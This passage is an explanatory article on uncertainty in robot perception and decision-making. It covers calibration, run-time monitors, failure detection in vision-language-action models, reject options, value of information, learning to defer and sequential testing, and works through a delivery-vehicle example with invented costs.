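Houlsby and colleagues derived the BALD formula by asking which example's label would, on average, most reduce the uncertainty about the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Calculating this directly means updating the model once for every candidate example and every possible label. But the expected reduction is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is symmetric, so it also equals the expected amount by which knowing the parameters would reduce the uncertainty about the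 label. The BALD formula calculates it in this second form, using outputs the models already give. Houlsby and colleagues also point out that a learner that uses entropy alone can keep requesting labels for inputs whose labels are simply noisy.

They worked with Gaussian processes, a type of model for which the calculation is fairly easy. For neural networks, engineers use ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times on the same image and switches off a different random set of units each time. Both take several runs per image. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the available approximations are either still too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety-critical use.

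An ensemble can also be unanimous and wrong. If every member learned from the labels that left out the bricks, they may all classify a brick as harmless, and the BALD score will then be close to zero. The tests in *probly* suggest that splitting uncertainty into two kinds is less useful in practice than the formula implies.

### Which remedy fits which doubt

*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) distinguishes two reasons for a model to withhold its answer. In ambiguity rejection, the input lies close to the boundary between classes (aleatoric uncertainty). In novelty rejection, the input lies far from the training data (epistemic uncertainty). A robot that withholds an answer must still choose what to do, and the reason for the doubt can guide that choice.

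If the view is blurred or blocked, the robot should look again. Aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks call irreducible, is irreducible only for a given picture. Training can't reveal what is behind a parked van, but a second picture from a metre to the left might. Ferreira and colleagues list further options for problems with the sensor or the weather, such as software that removes fog or water drops from the image, a backup sensor, or a higher-resolution sensor that uses too much power to run all the time.

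If the object is unfamiliar, a sharper picture may not help. Cityscapes, a widely used set of labelled street images, has no class for dogs, so a model trained only on its classes will mislabel a dog however clear the image is. Ferreira and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a better prediction to recover from novelty. The robot can ask a person, who may recognise the object, or stop safely if nobody is available. Much the same applies to odd versions of familiar things, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained on summer pictures. A laser can still detect a solid obstacle, which may be enough information for the vehicle to stop.

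If the instruction is ambiguous, the robot should ask the user. A robot told to fetch "the cup" may see two cups clearly, but it could not determine which one the user wants from more pictures, more training or a remote engineer's help.

Real cases often involve both kinds of uncertainty. Fog blurs the view and also makes the picture unlike training images from clear days, so both kinds of score may rise together. When they do, the robot cannot determine from the scores alone which remedy would work.

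### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

Suppose engineers program the vehicle to slow down whenever the classifier's confidence falls below 0.9. They are assuming that about nine in ten predictions made with 0.9 confidence are correct. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains it with the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct.

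To check it, engineers run the classifier on labelled images that they kept out of its training. They sort the outputs into bins by confidence and count how many in each bin are right. For 1,000 objects, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Average stated confidence | Objects | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 50% | 5 points |
| 75% | 200 | 65% | 10 points |
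| 95% | 700 | 90% | 5 points |

This classifier is overconfident in every bin. Its stated confidence implies 35 mistakes among its 700 most confident outputs, but there are 70. The usual summary, expected calibration error, weights each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the objects: 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6 percentage points. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also suggest looking at the largest gap, here 10 percentage points.

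Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network of a 1990s design, with ResNet, a 110-layer network, on photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Guo and colleagues link this overconfidence to the size of modern networks and the way people train them. Training penalises a network for giving the right class a low probability. Even after a large network gets nearly all its training images right, it can lower the penalty by making its probabilities more extreme. In one run, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

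To correct overconfidence, they recommend temperature scaling, which divides all the raw class scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. Engineers choose the number that best fits a set of labelled images outside the training data. A number above 1 lowers the confidence without changing which class scores highest. The method simplifies Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, much as Lewis and Gale did with a and b in 1994. Large networks are not always overconfident. *VOLTA* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which some newer designs, including the vision transformer, were both accurate and well calibrated.

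Good calibration alone does not make a confidence score useful. The classifier in the table is right 81% of the time. If it reported 81% for every object, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the robot could not use the score to tell which cases were doubtful. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), reflects both calibration and how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

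An average can also hide errors in particular conditions. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, studied language models carrying out tasks of up to 50 steps. Pooling all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. Similarly, a driverless car's calibration could look good over a whole year but be poor at night.

The standard check also covers only the top class, so the table doesn't test the 0.05 chance of a child that makes the delivery vehicle slow down. To test that number, engineers would have to collect the objects to which the classifier gave about a 5% chance of being a child and count how many were children. They would need thousands of such objects for a precise answer.

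### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Temperature scaling also relies on new images resembling the ones engineers used to fit it. When they do not, which is called distribution shift, a network can be wrong with high confidence.

Part of the reason is how classifiers compute probabilities. The network gives each class a raw score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing e^z for each class by the total over all classes. The probabilities always add up to 1, even for an object that belongs to none of the classes. With two classes, only the difference between the raw scores matters. A difference of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, 4 gives 0.98, and 8 gives 0.9997. In a simple classifier, this difference grows steadily with distance from the boundary between the classes. An object far beyond anything in the training data can therefore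 get the highest confidence, although the classifier has the least evidence about it. Deep networks are more complicated, but most also end in softmax, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that its raw output is often overconfident.

Suppose the vehicle's classifier gives most ordinary objects a confidence of 0.98, and gives the same score when it labels some strange object a bag. If the vehicle stops only when confidence is below 0.9, it drives on, and if the threshold is raised to 0.99, it stops for the strange object but also for most ordinary ones. No threshold separates the strange object from the ordinary ones, so the vehicle can't use the score to decide when to look again, ask someone or take a fallback action. Attackers can cause the same kind of error on purpose, for example by painting black lines on a road that the software takes for lane markings.

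Errors are also common on familiar data. The best results Ferreira and colleagues found on standard tests were about 91% accuracy for classifying photographs and a score of about 63% for detecting objects. A detection score of 100% would mean finding and outlining every object correctly.

### Monitors that check perception from outside

Because a network's own confidence can fail in this way, engineers add run-time monitors, which are separate programs that check the perception system while it works and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues sorts these monitors by what they examine.

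Some monitors examine the input. Simple image statistics can reveal drops of water on the lens or unusual lighting. For subtler changes, engineers train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It is worse at rebuilding images unlike those in its training data, so a large rebuilding error signals a novel image. Because this kind of monitor doesn't depend on the classifier, it works with any classifier but provides little information about whether a particular one will fail. For example, a snowy street may produce a large rebuilding error even though the classifier handles it correctly.

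Other monitors examine a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from image to answer. Engineers record which values are typical for the training images, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new image produces values far from them. To save memory, some systems record only which units are active. Unlike the input alone, activations reflect what the network has learned. Choosing which layer to monitor is difficult because the best choice varies between datasets and there are no agreed guidelines.

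A third approach compares sensors. If the camera software marks a stretch of road as clear and the laser measures something standing there, one of them is wrong. Two cameras can also check each other, since if only one detector reports an object, the other may have missed it. These checks work well for position and shape, but a simple distance measurement does not show whether an object is a bag.

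Monitors can also check whether outputs are consistent over time. Real objects don't vanish and reappear from one video frame to the next, or change class several times in a few seconds. In Tempe, the software's label for the woman crossing the road changed repeatedly, so such a check could have raised an alarm more than a second before the crash. The alarm would have helped only if the controller that takes over had responded by braking. This kind of check also can't detect a mistake that stays the same from frame to frame.

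Because the methods have different weaknesses, some teams combine them. Ferreira and colleagues describe a system for steering aircraft on the ground that used four monitors. In its developers' test data, the system kept the aircraft on the runway every time the neural network would have steered it off.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A monitor can miss an error or raise a false alarm, and lowering its threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. One common measure is the share of errors it catches when the threshold lets 95% of correct outputs through. Another is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 100%.

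Both measures can make a monitor look better than it would be on the road, because they ignore how rare errors are. Suppose the vehicle's software classifies 10,000 objects and gets 100 wrong. A monitor that catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 5% of correct outputs will give 80 true alarms and 495 false ones, and miss 20 errors. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, does reflect how rare errors are, and here it is only about one in seven. Uber held back its brakes in Tempe because it feared false alarms, so people may switch off or ignore a monitor that raises too many.

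Researchers also disagree about what a monitor should detect. Many papers test whether it can recognise data from outside the training distribution. Ferreira and colleagues argue that it should detect wrong outputs instead, since a classifier may handle unfamiliar images correctly and get familiar ones wrong. An earlier benchmark by Ferreira and others supports this view. In it, most monitors designed to detect unfamiliar data missed many of the classifier's errors and raised many false alarms. Several methods also did worse than in the papers that introduced them.

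Even a count of wrong outputs is only a rough guide to safety, because mistaking a tree for a street lamp may change nothing, while missing a pedestrian can kill. The survey therefore recommends testing the monitor as part of the whole machine, by running the same scenarios with and without it. Engineers can then measure how many dangerous events it prevents, how many remain, and how often it stops the machine needlessly. Simulators make this practical, though they leave out some of the unexpected events that happen on real streets.

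### Robots driven by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. It may not produce a list of detected objects that a monitor could check, so researchers try to detect when the task as a whole is going wrong. *SAFE* (2025) reports that such models succeed 80% to 90% of the time on tasks they were trained on and 30% to 60% of the time on new ones.

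Many of these models build each movement from tokens, small units like the word fragments in a language model, and give each token a probability. The obvious uncertainty score is the probability or entropy of the tokens. These scores did poorly in *SAFE*'s simulated tests on tasks new to the failure detectors. Their AUROC was between 50% and 54% for a model called OpenVLA, hardly better than guessing, and between 58% and 69% for another, π0-FAST.

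A small network that read the robot model's internal activations did much better, with an AUROC of 72% to 73% for OpenVLA and 80% to 84% for π0-FAST. It learned from recordings of successful and failed attempts at other tasks, and it worked on new ones because the activations during failures looked similar across tasks. Running the network added less than a millisecond to each step. For π0-FAST, a method that compares successive plans scored slightly higher, at 85%, but it needed ten sampled plans per step, and generating ten took more than twice as long as generating one.

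Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to make token probabilities a better guide to whether the robot will succeed. One method rewords the instruction in several ways ("pick up the coffee cup", "grab the mug") and averages the resulting confidences, while the robot still acts on the original wording. This consistently reduced calibration error in simulation. They also found that the probabilities were overconfident for some parts of a movement and underconfident for others, so they rescaled each part separately. Better calibration does not necessarily improve failure detection. A single rescaling of the final confidence keeps the attempts ranked in the same order, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged.

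Confidence in each step is also a poor guide to whether the whole task will succeed. If each step of a ten-step task is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on whether the errors fall in different attempts or the same ones. Lin and colleagues found that language-model agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

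*SAFE*'s detector needs recordings of failures, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect on real robots. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) instead combines two signals that need no examples of failure. The first is how far the model's last-layer activations are from those in its training data, relative to their usual spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). The second is how much the robot's successive plans disagree. The robot plans a short series of movements, carries out the first part, then takes a new picture and plans again, so the new plan overlaps the unused part of the old one. The overlapping parts usually match closely when the robot is succeeding and often diverge when it is failing. The score divides the mismatch by how far the robot is moving, because a centimetre matters more in slow, precise work. It also averages over time, so that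 one sensible change of plan does not set off an alarm.

They tested two robot models on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts per task for each model. They scored the detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the detector catches every failure without a false alarm. The scores also depend on how often the robot fails, so they are not directly comparable between tasks. On a kitchen task with one model, plan consistency scored 0.99 and activation distance 0.62. On a drawer task with the other model, activation distance scored 0.90 and plan consistency 0.83. An alarm that goes off when either signal is high was more dependable than either signal alone, scoring between 0.63 and 1.00 across all the tasks and models. It was not always better, though, and scored only 0.74 on that kitchen task. Planning took slightly longer, 139 milliseconds instead of 136 with one model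 and 78 instead of 77 with the other.

An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. *SAFE*'s detector learned from one label per attempt, so in training even the normal opening moments of a failed attempt counted as failure. This label noise makes it harder to tell whether an attempt failed and when the failure began. *FailureSpot* (2026) addresses it by training and testing the detector on individual moments.

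The combined alarm in *VLA-FAIL* can still miss confident failures. If the robot smoothly stops halfway through the task, or smoothly does something other than what it was told, its activations may look normal and its plans may be consistent with one another. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model that watches the camera images and judges whether the task is progressing, but *FailureSpot* notes that running a large model at every step takes a lot of computation. Seligmann and colleagues also warn that robots working around people cannot rely on these alarms alone for safety.

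## Choosing between acting, looking, stopping and asking

A robot needs more than a well-calibrated score to choose what to do. It has to weight the chance of each mistake by how serious that mistake would be, then compare the total with the drawbacks of stopping, looking again or asking.

### Chow's reject option

The oldest version of this calculation comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, let such a machine reject a character, or decline to classify it. Chow assigned a penalty to every pairing of a true character with a decision, because reading a 4 as an asterisk, for example, may do less harm than reading it as a 9. For each decision, including rejection, the machine multiplies the penalty under each possible character by that character's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the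 decision with the lowest total.

If all mistakes cost the same, the rule reduces to a threshold, which Chow studied in a second paper in 1970. The machine should reject whenever its highest class probability is below 1 − t, where

t = (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

Rejected characters went to "rescan or manual inspection", which are close to a robot's options of looking again and asking a person.

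Rejection also throws away correct readings. Chow proved that, at threshold t, each extra rejection removes t errors on average. With t = 0.1, ten more rejections prevent about one error and discard about nine correct readings. If the machine's probabilities are correct, the same result lets engineers calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without checking which readings were wrong.

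The penalty for rejecting can vary from case to case. For example, a vehicle can stop more easily on a quiet street than in a tunnel. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule that allows for this variation.

### Five plans for one object

Suppose the delivery vehicle has slowed down enough to have time for a second look or a question. The object ahead is either a person or something harmless. The costs below are invented, in arbitrary units:

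- Driving into a person costs 1,000. Driving on when there is no person costs nothing.
- Stopping costs 10, whatever the object is.
- Asking a remote human costs 4, and the human is right 98% of the time.
- A second look costs 1 and is right 90% of the time.

If the vehicle could only drive on or stop, Chow's rule would be enough. Here t is 10/1,000, or 0.01, so the vehicle should drive on only when the chance of a person is at most 1%. At a 5% chance, it should stop.

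The other options give it three more plans. The table shows the expected cost of each plan at that 5% chance.

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 |
| Stop | 10 |
| Ask, then drive on or stop | 4 + (0.05 × 0.98 × 10) + (0.05 × 0.02 × 1,000) + (0.95 × 0.02 × 10) = 5.68 |
| Look, then drive on or stop | 1 + (0.05 × 0.90 × 10) + (0.05 × 0.10 × 1,000) + (0.95 × 0.10 × 10) = 7.40 |
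| Look, then stop if the result is "person" and ask if it is "clear" | 1 + (0.14 × 10) + (0.86 × 4.37) = 6.16 |

In the third row, asking the human adds 4 to the total, and the three possible outcomes add the rest. The human may correctly report a person, so that the vehicle stops (0.49), miss a person, so that the vehicle hits them (1.00), or report a person who is not there, so that the vehicle stops needlessly (0.19). The fourth row has the same structure. Looking again adds less than asking, but a second look misses one person in ten, and those misses account for 5.00 of the row's total of 7.40.

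In the last row, the second look gives the result "person" 14% of the time (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10), and the vehicle stops. The other 86% of the time, the result is "clear", which lowers the chance of a person from 5% to about 0.6%. Driving on would then cost 5.81 on average, which is more than the 4.37 for asking a question. The 4.37 consists of 4 for asking and an average of 0.37 for the stops and collisions that may follow.

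Asking straight away has the lowest expected loss of the five plans. The figure for looking and then asking also assumes that the camera and the human make mistakes independently. If the human sees the same picture through a wet windscreen, both may miss the same child, and the true expected loss of that plan will be higher.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information can be calculated from the table. Without asking or looking again, the vehicle's best option is to stop, at a cost of 10. With the human's answer, its expected cost is 1.68, excluding the cost of asking. The answer is therefore worth 8.32, more than twice the cost of asking. A second look is worth 3.60 by the same calculation and costs 1, so its net gain is smaller.

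This difference in expected cost is the value of information. Ronald Howard set out the idea in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He asked how much a company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal an unknown quantity. That amount is the most that any real investigation of the quantity could be worth. A clairvoyant would cut the vehicle's expected cost to 0.5, because the vehicle would stop only for the 5% of objects that are people, so no camera, sensor or helper can be worth more than 9.5 here.

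Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. It does not know what the work will cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, its expected profit is 27/96. Learning its own costs would add only 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid has only twice the range of the costs, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much because the company can then decide whether to win the contract and at what price. Knowing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the two separate gains combined, because the company could then avoid every loss.

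The most uncertain quantity is not always the one worth asking about, because an answer that would not change the decision has no value. *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, also teaches this rule.

The vehicle faces such a case when the chance of a person is 50%. Uncertainty sampling would rank this object first for a question. But because the human is wrong 2% of the time, a reply of "clear" would still leave a 2% chance of a person, which is above the 1% threshold for stopping. The vehicle would stop after either answer, so the question has no value.

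If p is the chance that a person is present, asking and then following the answer has an expected loss of 4.2 + 29.6p. Driving on has an expected loss of 1,000p, which is lower than the loss from asking when p is below about 0.4%. Stopping has a loss of 10, which is lower than the loss from asking when p is above about 20%. Asking is therefore the best of the three only when p is between about 0.4% and 20%. That whole range is well below 50% because hitting a person is so much worse than stopping.

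At 50%, taking a second look, and asking a human only if the result is "clear", has an expected loss of 9.58, just under the 10 for stopping. The loss is lower because the vehicle moves forward only after two independent "clear" results. The advantage disappears if the second look and the human tend to make the same mistakes.

The best choice can also change for reasons unrelated to the camera image. Suppose several vehicles are waiting for the same remote human, and the delay raises the cost of a question from 4 to 6. At a 5% chance of a person, the expected cost is now 7.68 for asking immediately and 7.88 for looking first and then asking. Looking again and acting on the result still has an expected cost of 7.40, so it becomes the best plan once a question costs more than about 5.7. A robot with a fixed confidence threshold for asking would keep asking despite the delay.

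### Answering only some cases

Engineers often know how many questions their staff can handle but not how serious a mistake would be. In that case they can use selective classification, in which the classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. They measure its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, which is its error rate on those cases. If every unanswered case goes to a person, the help rate is 100% minus the coverage.

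The 1,000 invented objects used earlier to check calibration show the trade-off between coverage and error. If the classifier labels all of them, it is wrong 19% of the time. If it leaves out the 100 objects with the lowest confidence, coverage falls to 90% and the error rate to about 16%. If it labels only the 700 with the highest confidence, the error rate is 10%. Plotting error against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve.

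Ruggieri and Pugnana describe two ways to choose a point on the curve. Engineers can set a maximum error rate and answer as many cases as possible within it, or they can set a minimum coverage and make the error rate as low as possible. For the second, they sort labelled cases by confidence and put the threshold where the required share lies above it. To answer at least 70% of cases, for example, they reject the 30% with the lowest confidence. As with calibration, the labelled cases have to come from outside the training data.

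The usual form of the method counts every mistake equally. Merging harmless classes such as bags and leaves would again help, but a single error rate would still count a needless stop the same as a collision.

### Allowing for human mistakes

People are better at some cases than others. A remote worker may recognise a crouching child in daylight almost every time but do little better than guessing from a thermal image at night. Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, and selective classification does not account for who handles the rejected cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) used the term "learning to defer" for training a system to take these differences into account. The system learns both how to classify and when to leave a case to a particular human.

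Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, if all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is for the machine to defer when its highest class probability is no greater than the chance that the human will get the case right. Unlike a plain confidence threshold, this rule could have the machine keep a thermal image on which it is 70% sure, if the human is right about such images 60% of the time, and hand over a daylight image on which it is 90% sure, if the human is right about those 98% of the time.

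To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of classes. Each training example needs the true label and a record of what the human answered. As usual, training penalises the network for giving the true class a low probability. On examples that the human got right, it also penalises a low probability for "defer":

penalty = −log(probability of the true class) − h × log(probability of "defer")

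Here h is 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, for some kind of image, the most likely class is right 70% of the time and the human 90% of the time. The ideal network gives "defer" 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 and the most likely class 0.7/1.9 = 0.37, so it defers.

A simpler method is to train the classifier on its own, train a second model to predict when the human is right, and compare the two. This works if the classifier can learn everything, but a small one can't, and Mozannar and Sontag construct an example in which the method fails. Their data contain two groups, and the human classifies the larger group perfectly. A classifier that can only draw one straight line, trained on both groups, fails to separate the classes in either. If it learned only the smaller group and left the rest to the human, the pair would do about as well as possible. Likewise, a small network on the delivery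 vehicle might do better to concentrate on night images if the remote worker handles daylight well.

Collecting human answers for every training image is expensive. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) uses active learning to choose questions that teach the machine where the person goes wrong, using as few examples as possible. Later work also found that the 2020 penalty, when used with a limited type of network, can miss a perfect division of labour even when one exists. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) looks for penalties without this flaw.

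*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the method to several helpers, human or machine, each with its own cost. In one version, the main classifier is already trained and the system learns only where to send each case. This version probably better fits a company with a finished perception system, a larger model on a server and a few remote workers.

### Robots that price their questions

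Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply the value of information to robots and software assistants that take instructions. *Value of Information* (2026) uses a language model to simulate how a user might answer each possible question. It estimates how much each answer would improve the assistant's decision, weights each improvement by the likelihood of that answer, and subtracts a fixed penalty per question. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies separate penalties for asking a question and for the user's effort in answering it. It also counts what the assistant learns by acting and being corrected, so trying something can replace asking. This makes sense when a mistake is easy to undo, such as fetching the wrong cup.

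*CATWAY* (2026) is about robots whose instructions may be ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. Under its rule, a robot should ask a question only if the answer would reduce the expected cost of its decision by more than the cost of asking. One of the paper's cost tables sets the cost of asking about an unsafe instruction at twice the cost of asking about a clear one. The extra cost is what one would expect if the robot carried out one in 20 of the unsafe instructions that its user confirmed. Asking can therefore lead to harm, as it can for the delivery vehicle, where the remote human's mistakes add 1.00 to the cost of asking.

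Other systems measure the benefit of a question by uncertainty alone. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks a question when its entropy over the user's possible goals outweighs the burden of interrupting. This accounts for the user's time, but it treats uncertainty about which of two equally good cups to choose the same as uncertainty about whether to throw something away.

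*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tests whether vision-language models, which take images and text as input, respond to the penalty for asking a question. A simulated robot arm has failed at a task and must choose a repair. A correct repair adds 1 penalty point, and a wrong one adds 11 because the robot has to undo it and start again. A question adds 3. The simulated human names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected penalty is 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask (5.4 against 7.0), and one that is right 80% of the time should act (3.0 against 4.8). The break-even point is 59%, which rises to 82% if a question adds 1 point and falls to 24% if it adds 6. If it adds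 10, the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna stated these costs to six modest-sized open models (7 to 16 billion parameters). Three of the models asked every time, whether a question cost 1 or 10. Another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the stated cost of asking was low and its own diagnoses were poor. The models' stated confidence was no help. After failed grasps, one model always reported 50 out of 100 and another always reported 100. Pathak and Krishna conclude that engineers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs. They did not test frontier models, which may do better, and they had only about 35 test cases for each type of failure. Still, the calculation takes one line of ordinary code, so engineers have little reason to leave it to a model.

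Their robot could also check its force sensors, at a penalty of 0.5. Checking them became the best choice for four of the six models when asking a question carried a penalty of 6 or more, much as the queue makes a second look best for the delivery vehicle. The type of sensor mattered, and more pictures would have helped little. A classifier trained on the force data identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time, while the best one trained on camera images did so 55% of the time.

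### If nobody knows the costs

One objection is that nobody can say how many stopped deliveries would be as bad as hitting a person. Ruggieri and Pugnana note that even the penalty for declining to answer is hard to set and depends heavily on the context. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes one way around the problem, which is to limit how often the classifier declines in each class.

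Engineers still judge how bad each outcome is, even when they don't write down numbers. If they program a vehicle to stop whenever the chance of a person is above 1%, they have treated a collision as 100 times as bad as a stop. Only such ratios matter, since doubling every penalty leaves the best plan the same. Some conclusions hold over a very wide range of ratios. The next table repeats the calculation for a 5% chance of a person and changes only the penalty for hitting them.

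| Plan | Collision costs 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 5.00 | 50.00 | 500.00 | 5,000.00 |
| Stop | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Ask, then drive on or stop | 4.78 | 5.68 | 14.68 | 104.68 |
| Look, then drive on or stop | 2.90 | 7.40 | 52.40 | 502.40 |
| Look, then stop or ask | 6.07 | 6.16 | 7.06 | 16.06 |

Driving on without checking is never the best plan across a thousandfold range of collision penalties. It would be best only if hitting a person were less than about five times as bad as stopping, which is implausible. The conclusion about the 50% case is equally robust, since stopping is better than asking there for any collision penalty above 100.

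The choice among looking, asking and stopping changes more easily. As a collision gets worse, the best plan goes from looking again to asking, then to doing both, and finally to stopping at once. The choice also depends on the helper's accuracy. If the human were right 95% of the time instead of 98%, asking straight away would have an expected loss of 7.45, while looking first and then asking would lower it to about 6.6. Engineers can measure some of what this choice depends on, such as the helper's accuracy and the length of a queue.

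Minimizing cost also raises a moral objection. With a collision cost of 1,000, the lowest-cost plan is to ask, and the vehicle then hits a person in one of every 1,000 such encounters (0.05 × 0.02). The person in the road did not agree to that risk in exchange for a faster delivery. In a 1980 paper in the same collection, Howard argues that nobody may impose a large risk of death on others without their consent, however useful the result. Engineers could respect this by first ruling out every plan whose chance of hitting someone is above a fixed limit, then comparing the costs of the rest. With a limit of one in 5,000, the vehicle would have to stop, or else look before asking, which cuts the risk to one in 10,000.

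Wrong probabilities may be a bigger practical problem than wrong costs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. But the rule only requires knowing which side of a threshold the true probability is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. A vehicle choosing between driving on, stopping and asking should stop whether the chance of a person is 30% or 60%. Errors matter far more at low probabilities. If the classifier reports a 0.3% chance when the true chance is 3%, the vehicle drives on at an expected cost of 30, when asking would have reduced that to about 5.

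## Waiting and gathering more data

The delivery vehicle's second look at an object is right 90% of the time. If too much doubt remains, the vehicle can look again, so it needs a rule for when to stop looking.

### When to stop taking readings

The classic rule for deciding whether to gather more data dates from the Second World War. According to Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis met the problem as analysts in the US government's Statistical Research Group, and it led the statistician Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis. Standard tests fixed the number of observations in advance, whereas in Wald (1945), *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, the decision to take another observation depends on the results so far.

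His sequential probability ratio test chooses between two hypotheses, here "person" and "harmless object". After each reading, the robot computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all its readings so far if the object is a person, divided by their probability if it is harmless. The robot concludes that the object is harmless if the ratio falls to a lower threshold A, and that it is a person if the ratio rises to an upper threshold B. Otherwise, it takes another reading.

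The thresholds depend on how many mistakes the engineers will accept. Let α be the chance of taking a harmless object for a person, and β the chance of taking a person for a harmless object. The inequalities in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* then give, to a close approximation:

A = β / (1 − α) and B = (1 − β) / α

With both error rates at 1%, A is 1/99 and B is 99. If each reading is right 90% of the time, a "person" reading is nine times as likely when a person is there as when no one is (0.9 against 0.1). Each "person" reading multiplies the ratio by 9 and each "clear" reading divides it by 9, so one of each cancels out. A lead of two "person" readings gives a ratio of 81, which is below B, and a lead of three gives 729. The robot therefore stops taking readings when one kind leads the other by three.

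Because 729 is well above 99, the actual error rate is about 0.14%. The robot takes 3.7 readings on average, while a majority vote over a fixed number of readings would need nine to be as accurate. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer readings on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

Some runs are much longer than average. Three readings are enough 73% of the time, but about 7% of the time the robot needs seven or more, and the test sets no upper limit. Less accurate sensors also need more readings. If each reading is right only 65% of the time, one side has to lead by eight, which takes about 26 readings on average.

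The two error rates can differ. Engineers might accept stopping needlessly for 5% of harmless objects but missing only one person in 10,000. The vehicle would then stop when "person" readings outnumber "clear" readings by two, and drive on only when "clear" readings outnumber "person" readings by five.

### Why successive frames repeat the same mistake

These figures assume that errors in different readings are independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second could supply three agreeing frames in a tenth of a second, and the test would then give an error rate of 0.14%. The real rate would be much higher, because a child in a pale coat who looks like a plastic bag in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

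In *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) describe a robot that stands still and looks at a still scene. Its detector will respond to every image in nearly the same way, so they expect the robot to learn nothing new after the first few. How strongly errors repeat depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for driverless perception, contrasts two causes of error in locating an oncoming car. Rain disturbs each measurement separately, so those errors can be treated as independent, whereas a car surface that reflects badly causes the same error every time.

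In an invented example, a detector misreads 5% of objects in every frame because of how they look from the vehicle's position, and misreads each of the others in about 5% of frames at random. A single frame is right about 90% of the time. Three agreeing frames multiply the odds by about 16, instead of the 729 expected if errors were independent between frames at 90% accuracy. If both hypotheses were equally likely at the start, the answer is wrong about 6% of the time. More agreeing frames do not help, because a persistent error produces the same agreement.

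Wald's test can keep its error rates when readings are not independent, but the robot has to compute the likelihood ratio for the whole sequence, which requires knowing how the errors depend on one another. The formulas for the average number of readings no longer hold.

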